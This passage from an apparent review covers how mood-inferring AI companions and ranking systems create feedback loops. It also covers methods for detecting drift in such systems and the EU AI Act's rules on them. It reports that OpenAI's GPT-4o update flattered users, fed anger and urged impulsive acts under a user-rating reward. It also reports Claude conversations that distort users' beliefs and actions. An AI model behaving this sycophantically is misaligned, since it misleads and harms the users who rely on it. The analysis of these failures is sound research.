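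Even so, the model's valence estimates did not get worse. Their average error was 1.27 points in the first week and 1.15 in the second, with no statistically reliable trend over the 14 days. This counts against the idea that people's adaptation quickly ruins an affect model. But the nightly summaries may have made up for a change in how people wrote, or opposite adjustments such as P12's and P18's may have cancelled out. The trend analysis also did not cover errors in arousal, where changes in how strongly people word things would matter most.

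User satisfaction would have been a poor indicator of these errors. After each session, participants rated how well PAIR had understood them, and these ratings were almost unrelated to the size of the model's error (correlations of −0.01 for valence, 0.03 for arousal and 0.10 for control). One reason is that 96 percent of the ratings were at least 5 out of 7, so they varied little. Another is that participants never saw the model's estimates. They felt understood when the companion asked about their situation and acknowledged their feelings before giving advice, which it could do well even when its estimate was wrong.

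PAIR prompted participants for a correction only when they rated its understanding at 4 or lower, and they wrote one in 4 percent of sessions. The study could still measure the model's errors because participants rated their moods every time. A commercial app that relied only on complaints would get no correction for a mistaken mood estimate if the user enjoyed the conversation.

### Companions that match their users' tone

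Much larger collections of conversations exist, but they lack mood ratings. For *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations with companion chatbots that people posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. They used a classifier to score the emotions in each message.

The chatbots' replies tended to express the same emotions as the messages they answered. The link was strongest for joy. A message that scored 0.3 higher for joy typically received a reply that scored 0.1 higher, while a message that scored 0.3 higher for anger received a reply that scored only about 0.03 higher. Overall, the chatbots expressed more joy and optimism than their users, and less anger and disgust.

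The average similarity of 0.46 that Chu and colleagues report between the emotions in users' messages and those in the replies is weaker evidence than it looks. They stress that it is far above zero, but emotion scores are never negative, so this measure can't fall below zero even for unrelated messages. More convincingly, real partners' emotions followed each other more closely than those of randomly paired speakers, though this could happen because both partners are discussing the same happy or upsetting event.

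The researchers' classifier produced the emotion scores long after the conversations, so the chatbots did not act on them. The chatbots may have inferred users' moods while writing their replies, or may only have continued in the style of the conversation. Some of the conversations were also role-play, where an angry line may belong to a character and not to the person typing. People also choose which conversations to post, and Chu and colleagues warn that their collection over-represents sensational exchanges.

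Users may also match the chatbot, which would be a bigger problem for an affect model. If a companion is always cheerful and its users pick up the habit, their messages will partly reflect its tone. Chu and colleagues checked who first expressed each emotion strongly, and for seven of the eight emotions they studied, it was usually the user. That fits with chatbots following their users, but half of the excerpts had five messages or fewer, too few to show a habit that develops over weeks.

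In *Decoding dynamic emotional valence in GenAI interactions*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) used logs from a laboratory task to study how AI replies affected students doing academic writing. Across 886 sequences, they found that good answers tended to keep students in a positive state, while poor answers tended to precede a worse one. The researchers inferred these states from the students' prompts and later interviews, and the AI did not use them. Poor answers may well have frustrated the students, but difficult requests could have produced both the poor answers and the frustration. The students also already knew how the task had turned out when they described their feelings in the interviews.

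### Familiarity and relief

People's view of a chatbot can change over a month even when its design doesn't. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited people who already used Replika or Character.AI and asked them to talk once a week to a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1, which had short, generic instructions and could refer to earlier sessions. At first, participants saw it quite differently from their own companions. From the third week, their ratings of it, such as those for its apparent ability to think and their engagement with it, moved closer to those they had given their companions.

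The study involved no mood inference, so any effect on an affect model is a guess. But people probably write differently to a stranger than to something they regard as a companion, and a model trained on first-week messages might infer mood less accurately from fourth-week ones. Factors other than growing familiarity could also explain the result. Of the 110 people who completed the first week, 84 completed the fourth, and those who warmed to the chatbot may have been more likely to stay. Participants also answered the same questions every week, which could have made their answers more uniform.

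Diaries give some idea of why people return to chatbots. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) asked 24 people who regularly used general chatbots for emotional support to write about their conversations for two weeks. All 24 mentioned convenience. One wrote that the AI was "there whenever I'm in trouble", and most described it as an easy source of positive emotions, information and advice. The researchers also read the participants' chats and concluded that the chatbots' uniformly positive and personalised language seemed to encourage trust and make it easier to forget that the chatbots were machines.

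The participants described their own relief, and no affect model measured it. They were frequent users by design, so the study excluded people who had tried a chatbot, found it useless and stopped. The study also cannot separate the effect of a reply from the effect of writing a problem down.

If relief does bring people back to an app, the app's data could change even if their moods and ways of writing stay the same. Suppose a user has 10 bad evenings a month and 20 ordinary ones. At first she opens the app on 5 of the bad evenings and 4 of the ordinary ones, so 56 percent of her conversations take place on bad evenings. Once she learns that the app comforts her, she opens it on 9 bad evenings and still on 4 ordinary ones, and the share rises to 69 percent. An estimate of her mood based on her conversations would show her getting worse, though she has as many bad evenings as before and gets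 comfort on more of them.

### Facebook's reaction weights

Facebook's ranking system responded to emotional signals on a far larger scale than any AI companion. Besides "like", users can react to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that, according to internal documents, the ranking algorithm counted each of these reactions as five likes from 2017. Considering reactions alone, a post with 100 likes and 20 angry reactions would score 100 + 5 × 20 = 200, the same as a post with 200 likes.

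Facebook's theory was that posts with many reactions kept people engaged, whichever emotion the reactions expressed. It was not estimating moods here, and it ignored what a reaction meant. Someone may click "angry" because they share the author's outrage, because the news itself is upsetting, or because they dislike the post and want to see fewer like it. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had suggested the angry face to a user who wanted a "dislike" button, but anyone who used it that way helped promote the posts they disliked.

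Facebook eventually cut the weight of "angry" reactions to zero. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* reports that internal research in 2018 linked large numbers of these reactions to low-quality news, toxic posts and health misinformation, and that reducing their weight limited the spread of such content. The blog post *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* says that the cut to zero had no effect on engagement, which suggests that the company had gained little from the extra weight.

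It is easy to overstate how much the formula favored anger. Reason points out that "love" received the same kind of boost as "angry", and that users clicked "love" about 11 billion times a week, compared with 429 million times for "angry". In total, the formula rewarded affection roughly 25 times as much as anger. But these totals can hide differences between posts, because a divisive political post may attract mostly "angry" clicks while family photographs get the "love" clicks.

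These accounts show a company acting on an ambiguous emotional signal and then changing its mind, but not whether the formula made users angrier or led them to click "angry" more often. The later experiment on X found that hostile posts can raise anger, but Facebook recorded clicks, and a user might click "angry" more often simply because the feed contained more infuriating posts.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

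OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in unusual detail. Besides flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company had found the ratings useful before, because a thumbs-down usually meant that something had gone wrong. But user feedback can also favor agreeable answers, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the flattery worse.

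OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

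User feedback helped to cause GPT‑4o's sycophancy and also helped to reveal it. One likely reason is that a rating of a single reply measures something different from a complaint about a chatbot's general manner. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

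OpenAI does not say in its account that the system estimated users' moods. The reward came from ratings of replies, and the training changed the model for everyone. The cause of the flattery also remains partly uncertain. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. It does not report retraining the model without the new reward signal, which would have shown how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

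### Conversations that users like and sometimes regret

The GPT-4o account gives no figures for how users rated the flattering replies, but Anthropic has published such figures for a related problem in its own chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower people, meaning they might leave them with false beliefs, value judgements that were not really their own, or actions that conflicted with their values. For example, a chatbot might declare someone's partner "toxic" after hearing one side of an argument, or write a message to an ex-partner that the user sends unchanged.

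An automated classifier examined about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. By Anthropic's count, about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In most cases, users kept asking Claude what to do or whether they were right, rather than Claude pressing its views on them.

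Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or made a judgement that was not their own. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude came back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. But when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, the share stayed above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

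The low ratings are less informative than they seem because the classifier often identified a harmful action by the user's expression of regret, and people who say they regret a conversation tend to rate it badly. The high ratings also have other possible explanations. People choose which conversations to rate, and someone who asks for reassurance and gets it may be especially likely to leave a rating. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more cautious reply. The experiments on sycophancy, which randomly assigned people to different chatbots, do make a real preference for agreement more plausible.

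Training directly on these ratings would reward many of the risky conversations. Anthropic's training uses a preference model, which predicts the replies that people prefer, and Sharma and colleagues tested whether one such model had the same bias. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model's scores to choose among them. This barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The result is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but the preference model offered little protection.

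The study's closest category to mood is vulnerability, which covers users who seem to be in a crisis or under severe strain. The study did not measure mood itself, and Claude did not act on the classifier's results. In the rated conversations, signs of vulnerability became much more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues consider three explanations. More users may have been in trouble, although the researchers doubt that this would follow such a clear trend. Users may have become more comfortable talking about their troubles. The mix of people who rate conversations may have changed, for instance because better models gave people fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about. An affect model that read these conversations would report more distress in all three cases, even though only the first would mean that users were worse off.

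## Methods for telling a changed mood from a changed signal

We can't tell from conversation logs alone whether users feel different or only write differently. In the example of a thousand users, the app receives the same 290 flat messages and 710 others whether half of the low users have recovered (change A) or many have only learned to sound cheerful (change B). A method that uses only the messages must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

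### Why monitoring the messages fails

One way to estimate how many users are low is to assume that people in each mood still write as they did before the app began to act. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

share of low users = (share of flat messages − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20)

Here 0.80 is the share of low users who originally wrote flatly, and 0.20 is the share of other users who did. If 29 percent of messages are flat, the formula gives 15 percent, which is correct after change A but half the true share after change B. Replacing 0.80 with 0.50, the share of low users who still write flatly after change B, gives 0.09 / 0.30, which is the correct 30 percent. But a developer could learn the 0.50 figure only by finding out which users are low. Without it, the messages are consistent with any share of low users from about 11 percent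 upwards, even if everyone else writes as before.

Drift detectors do not solve this. One that monitors inputs would detect the fall in flat messages from 38 to 29 percent, but it would raise the same alarm for A and B. It could also miss a change. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes "target drift", which can make a model less accurate while its inputs look the same. This would happen to an affect model if some low users began to sound cheerful while an equal number of contented users, bored with the app, began to write flatly.

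Monitoring the model's errors requires labels, and it may not help even when labels are available. In simulations by Gower-Winter and colleagues, a detector called DDM, which raises an alarm when errors increase, missed performative drift in every setting. The feedback loops in these simulations did not make the model less accurate, and could make it more accurate.

A correct alarm doesn't always mean the developer should retrain. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) discusses earlier work on cases where the data become noisier but the best rule for classifying them stays the same. Updating the model in such cases can make it worse. If users get tired of a daily mood question and start tapping answers at random, retraining on those answers may spoil a mapping from signals to moods that was still good.

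### Checking the users who seem fine

A few trustworthy labels can distinguish change A from change B, especially if they come from users the model did not flag. Of the 710 unflagged users, 30 (4 percent) are low after change A and 150 (21 percent) after change B. The gap is smaller among the 290 flagged users, of whom 41 percent are low after change A and 52 percent after change B.

The difference matters for small samples. If a developer checked 50 unflagged users at random, about 2 would be low after change A and about 11 after change B, so the two changes would be easy to tell apart. In a sample of 50 flagged users, the expected numbers are 21 and 26, and a sample taken after change A would include 26 or more low users by chance about one time in 12.

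Apps have a natural tendency to check the wrong people, because a question such as "You seem down, is that right?" goes only to users the model has flagged. Checking both groups also gives the overall share of low users, with no assumption about how anyone writes:

share of low users = 0.29 × share low among flagged + 0.71 × share low among unflagged

This gives 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15 after change A and 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 after change B, both correct.

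The calculation works only if the app has not influenced the labels. If the 150 low users who sound cheerful also tap "fine", the check finds no low users among the unflagged, and the formula gives 15 percent after change B. This figure is wrong, but it matches the result of the failed correction, so the developer could not detect the error by comparing the two.

Nobody can observe a felt state directly, so no label is completely safe from this problem. Each method below limits a particular kind of influence or is meant to work around it.

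### Forced predictions in a checkerboard pattern

Gower-Winter and colleagues designed CheckerBoard detection to find performative drift when a developer does not know whether there is any. It temporarily ignores the deployed model and assigns predictions according to a fixed pattern. Applied to a score for how flat a message sounds, it would work like this:

1. Divide the scale into bands. Treat messages in alternate bands as coming from low users and the rest as coming from contented users, whatever the affect model would have predicted.
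2. After a set number of messages, called the trial length, swap the two treatments.
3. Within each trial, compare the first messages with the last ones. Calculate how much more or less common correctly and incorrectly classified examples have become.
4. After many trials, compare the changes for correct predictions with those for incorrect ones, using the Mann-Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers by their ranks. If the difference is too large to put down to chance, report performative drift.

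Swapping the app's predictions separates the system's influence from outside events. Exams may make messages flatter for weeks, but that effect doesn't stop and start whenever the app changes its predictions.

Most of the experiments used 100,000 simulated examples, with 50 runs for each setting. Detection improved as the drift got stronger and the trials got longer. One set of runs simulated self-defeating loops, which resemble an app whose sympathetic replies make flat messages rarer. The method detected fairly strong drift in every run, drift a tenth as strong in half of the runs, and drift a hundredth as strong in 4 percent. It also reported drift in 10 percent of the runs that had none, so its detections of the weakest drift can't be distinguished from false alarms. Across all experiments, the false alarm rate was between 0 and 20 percent. The researchers consider this low, but they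 had set the test's threshold at 0.01, which should keep the rate near 1 percent for each test.

The method also worked well on real water quality and loan data with artificial drift added. It failed on credit card data in which only 0.17 percent of cases belonged to the rarer class. An app meant to detect rare, severe distress could have the same difficulty.

The method also works poorly alongside a deployed model. In one comparison, detection fell from 100 to 58 percent when a classifier that caused its own drift handled a quarter of the examples, and to 4 percent when it handled half. The classifier quickly pushed the data into a settled state, leaving little further change to detect. The data from a mood app that has been running for years may already be in that state.

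Even where it works, CheckerBoard detection can't tell a change in mood from a change in how users express it. It detects changes in how often certain inputs occur, not in what they mean, and flat messages from users in a low mood become rarer in both A and B. It also requires knowing which predictions were correct, which depends on the labels that are in doubt.

The most serious drawback is that the app treats some distressed users as if they were fine whenever the pattern labels flat messages as contented. Gower-Winter and colleagues accept that developers will need another method where deliberate misclassification is unethical. To test for drift, a music service could reasonably play the wrong playlist for an hour, but an app that people turn to in a crisis shouldn't ignore them.

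### Inferring a mood and not acting on it

A holdout group is a gentler form of experiment. The system infers mood for some randomly chosen people or moments but doesn't act on the inference. Outside events affect both groups alike, so a lasting difference between them comes from the system's actions.

The table compares a holdout group of 1,000 people with groups of the same size after changes A, B and C. In C, the app's label leads some wrongly flagged users to call themselves low. For the second and third rows, we assume a criterion that the app has not influenced.

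| | Holdout | Change A | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat messages | 38% | 29% | 29% | 38% |
| Unflagged users who are low | 10% | 4% | 21% | 10% |
| Flagged users who are low | 63% | 41% | 52% | 63% |
| Flagged users who report being low | 63% | 41% | 52% | 82% |

The fall in flat messages shows that the app changed something, but not what. The share of unflagged users who are low is more informative, because it falls by more than half in A and doubles in B. In C, only the reports differ. If the developer relied only on those reports, the app would appear to have lowered the mood of 70 people. A holdout group therefore shows that the app caused a change, but whether the developer can separate mood, report and expression still depends on what they measure in each group.

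Whether a developer holds out people or moments affects which changes the comparison can detect. Holding out moments, as in a micro-randomised trial, is an efficient way to measure how a single message affects someone's mood. But a user who has learned to hide bad moods will keep hiding them on evenings when the app does nothing, so comparing moments would miss most of change B. To detect habits like this, the developer should hold out people whose moods the app has never acted on.

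A large company would need only a small share of its users, since about 350 people per group would be enough to detect a change like B. The ethical problem is that some of them will be in distress and receive no response. Boeken and colleagues note that experiments of this kind are often neither desirable nor ethical when the stakes are high.

A developer could offer everyone the same help in a crisis and withhold only optional extras, such as breathing exercises, from a holdout group. This design would not measure the effects of the crisis help. But it is often unclear whether people in the holdout group lose anything by missing the extras. In the trial with medical interns, messages seemed, if anything, to lower mood after a good week.

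### Keeping the inference away from the answer

Change C happens because people learn what the system has inferred. To test for it, researchers can give every flagged user the same exercise but tell only a randomly chosen half that they seem low. Any difference between the two halves' later reports must then come from the label. *Mental AI* predicts that reports will move towards an interpretation the system discloses, and more so than if the system withholds it or presents it as one of several uncertain possibilities.

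This design separates the effect of naming a mood from the effect of the exercise. It does not fully separate what people report from how they feel, because being told that one seems low can be depressing. It takes little extra work, since the two versions differ by only a sentence.

Researchers can also delay showing users the inferred mood instead of withholding it entirely. In the PAIR study, users rated their mood before they saw anything the model had inferred. The inference made in a session therefore couldn't affect that session's first rating, but what the companion had said on previous days could still affect it.

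Withholding an inference from someone may be dishonest, particularly if it concerns a serious risk to them. In the European Union, people also have a legal right to know that a system is reading emotions from their face or voice. The AI Act's transparency obligations have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm COBALT. A developer can therefore delay telling users what such a system inferred about them on a given evening, but can't hide from them that it makes inferences.

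An app's score can influence raters in the same way as users. A clinician who has seen the app's distress score may find more distress in the interview. Blinded raters do not know the score or whether the app acted on it, so they cannot simply copy the model's judgement. They should not use the same model in their other work either, because the experiments with faces showed that people can learn a classifier's bias and keep it when judging new cases.

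Blinding protects the rater's judgement from bias, but a blinded rater who reads only messages will still make the same mistake as the affect model if users in a low mood have learned to write cheerfully. An interview gives the rater more evidence, though it still depends on what the person is willing to say. Raters are most useful for detecting changes in expression, because they could score how cheerful messages sound when the writers had the same mood by an independent measure. If messages from users in an equally low mood sound more cheerful after a month with the app, expression has changed.

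Trained raters are expensive, and they read or hear things that people may have told a chatbot because no human was listening. Raters should have access only with the person's explicit consent. But the people who consent may be those with the least to hide, which would make the sample less representative.

Waiting before asking people about their mood can remove influences that fade quickly. Someone who has just had a friendly conversation with a chatbot, for example, may rate their mood generously out of politeness. *Mental AI* recommends delayed measures, private reports and observations of behavior to separate real changes in self-interpretation from a wish to give the expected answer. A survey sent by a research team the next morning, and not written in the chatbot's voice, would probably reduce that wish.

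A delay is less suited to measuring the mood itself. Last night's gloom may have lifted by morning, and the person may recall it poorly. Waiting also won't remove a lasting change, such as a new habit of calling excitement "anxiety". A long break from the app might weaken the habit, but it takes support away from people who rely on the app. The break can also alter the mood being studied, as in the four-week chatbot trial, where users were sad when their conversations ended.

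### Testing whether people's standards have changed

Someone can report less distress because they feel less of it, or because they now use a different standard for what counts as distress. Psychologists call the second response shift. *Mental AI* treats it as separate from criterion endogeneity because response shift can follow any intervention, including one without AI. Daily conversations with an app about feelings could easily cause it.

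One common check is the "then-test". At the end of a study, people rate how they feel now and rate again how they felt at the start. Suppose a user originally rated their distress at 6 out of 10 and now rates it at 4, but by their present standard rates the starting point at 5. On this evidence, their distress has fallen by one point, and the other point of apparent improvement comes from the new standard. The test is weak because it relies on memory. People don't remember last month's mood very well, and someone who believes the app has helped may remember their earlier distress as worse than it was.

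Another check uses short descriptions of fictional people. For example, users read about a student whose heart races before an exam, rate how anxious the student is, and rate the same description again a month later. Because the description is the same, a different rating suggests that the user's standard has changed. A holdout group should rate the descriptions too, because repeating any question can alter the answers. This check assumes that people judge themselves and fictional characters by the same standard, which may not be true if the app has talked only about the user.

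Both checks test only how people report their moods, not how they express them. They take a few minutes and pose little ethical difficulty, although descriptions of distress may upset some people or teach them new words for their own feelings. A larger risk is that a developer will use the result to adjust new ratings back to the old standard. A person's standard may have changed because they learned to recognise a feeling they used to overlook, and the adjustment would then discard a better description of how they feel.

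### Separating the forecast from the effect of acting on it

Hospitals have a similar problem with models that prompt treatment, and statisticians have worked on it for longer. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) discusses models that predict hospital readmissions. Follow-up appointments for high-risk patients can prevent the readmissions a model predicts, making its correct warnings look like false alarms.

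Their solution is to estimate how accurate the predictions would be if every patient got the same treatment. The simplest version makes treatment partly random and then weights the results. Suppose a mood app flags 380 users on Monday, sends an exercise to 342 of them, and leaves a random tenth, 38 users, alone. Without the exercise, 63 percent of flagged users would be low on Friday. The exercise helps half of those it reaches:

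| | Users | Low on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Got the exercise | 342 | 108 |
| Left alone | 38 | 24 |
| All flagged users | 380 | 132 |

Each of the 38 users left alone represents ten flagged users. Weighted accordingly, they represent 240 low users out of 380, or 63 percent, the same share as before, so the model still forecasts well. Only 132 of the 380 flagged users, or 35 percent, were actually low, because the exercise works. A developer who ignored the exercise might take that lower figure to mean that the model had failed.

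Researchers can also do this without randomising, by estimating from records how likely each patient was to get each treatment. The records must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. For most versions of the method, every kind of patient must also have had some chance of getting each treatment. Feng and colleagues point out that this second condition is more likely to fail as the model gets more accurate. An app that always sends an exercise when a score passes 0.5 violates that condition completely, because there are no flagged users without an exercise to compare with those who got one.

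The researchers compared six monitoring procedures, each pairing one of three definitions of acceptable performance with either randomised or ordinary records, and a naive procedure that ignored the effects of treatment. In simulations where the model suddenly became less accurate, the naive procedure was the fastest to detect a decline that affected everyone, but could be among the slowest when the decline affected only some patients. The most sensitive of the six checked whether predictions had become overconfident for any group of patients, but its alarms are harder to interpret than a fall in an ordinary accuracy score. Randomising helped in only some cases, mainly when accuracy fell for the treatment that clinicians chose less often.

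*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a related method that controls false alarms even when the model keeps updating and clinicians change how they use it. The paper cautions that monitoring only patients who received standard care works best if treatment decisions don't hide the cases where the model has become much worse. A mood app that always helps the users who sound saddest would hide those cases.

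Boeken and colleagues prove that, unless developers make further assumptions, they can't use data from a deployed system to learn how signals and outcomes would be related without it, however much data they collect. In their simulated example, a warning system cuts bad outcomes from about half of cases to about 3 percent. A model retrained on those results underestimates the risk and stops issuing warnings, so bad outcomes return to roughly their old level.

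One remedy is to record what people intend to do before they see the model's prediction. A counsellor reads a student's file, writes down a plan, then sees the prediction and decides what to do. The plans show what counsellors would have done without the system, and the outcomes of deployed cases show what tends to happen to similar students after each action. Together, they give an estimate of the outcomes without the system, while every student still gets its help. In a simulated example, this approach showed before release that a retrained model would raise the rate of bad outcomes by about 47 percentage points.

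An automated companion has no counsellor, but it could draft and store the reply it would have given without the inferred mood, then send its usual reply. The estimate would still need real examples of how users respond to replies like the stored ones. It also requires the prediction to affect the outcome only through the recorded action. The companion would therefore have to record any remark it makes that the user seems low, since that remark could change what the user reports.

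These methods mainly help with change A, where an action alters people's moods. Boeken and colleagues assume that deployment changes the outcome but not the inputs, which rules out change B. Change C is a problem for both approaches because they rely on the recorded outcome. In a hospital example from Feng and colleagues, staff may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom the model has already labelled high-risk. They list this as a possible source of bias, but their six procedures do not correct for it.

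These methods are moderately demanding. Recording intentions takes up professionals' time, and weighting requires the app to leave some flagged people without help. This group can be small, but estimates based on very few people are imprecise. If only 1 percent of the 380 flagged users had gone without the exercise, the developer's estimate would have been based on about four people.

### Training a model to withstand drift

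A developer could try to make the affect model less sensitive to drift instead of diagnosing it. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2025) presents a system called GDAN. One part learns to describe examples without revealing whether they date from before or after the drift. A classifier makes predictions from these descriptions, while another part converts new examples back into what they would have looked like before the drift. Training requires labelled examples from before the drift and after its first step.

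The researchers tested GDAN on credit data with artificial drift added in ten steps. The table shows accuracy in percent when every step pushed the data in the same direction.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never retrained | 71.5 | 67.9 | 63.2 |
| Original model on converted examples | 72.7 | 71.8 | 67.5 |
| GDAN's own classifier | 76.0 | 71.9 | 56.8 |
| Model retrained at every step | 71.4 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

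GDAN's classifier did best at first but was worse than the unmodified original model from the eighth step. Converting the examples for the original model helped less, but for longer. When the model causing the drift was retrained at each step, the direction of the drift changed, and GDAN's classifier was worse than the original by the fourth step. The model retrained at every step kept its accuracy but needed new labels each time.

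For mood, GDAN would in effect estimate how a user would have written before getting to know the app. This might help after change B, at least while users kept changing in the same direction. It could do harm after change A, because some of the difference between old and new messages is real recovery, and a system trained to hide that difference might hide the recovery too. Correct labels should limit the damage, but the system would learn the wrong conversion from labels that the app has influenced. GDAN corrects for drift without identifying its cause, so it does not separate changes in mood, report and expression.

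Another objection to this method, which the other methods mostly avoid, is that it can override users' choice to hide their mood. Some users sound cheerful because they do not want an app to know that they are sad. They are entitled to make that choice, even though a model that learns to detect their sadness may be more accurate.

### The European rule on feedback loops

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to prevent, or at least minimise, feedback loops in which biased outputs affect the system's later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

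The rule does not yet apply to mood inference. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but lawmakers postponed it that July through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emotion recognition. The date is August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

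The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions among the practices banned since February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that it is unclear whether the ban covers systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a meeting transcriber that also detects moods.

Many mood-aware products may fall outside the rule on feedback loops. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, explains that the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. A system that analyses a face on camera is covered, but a companion chatbot that infers sadness from typed words probably isn't, unless it counts as high-risk for another reason.

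Developers covered by the rule will have to decide for themselves what it requires, at least at first. Article 15 does not specify how to detect a feedback loop or which criterion to check a system against. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, but by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies wider legal problems in the same article.

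Article 15's provision on feedback loops also applies only to systems that keep learning. An affect model that never changes can still become less accurate as its users learn to hide their moods from it, and the provision would not require its developer to check for this.
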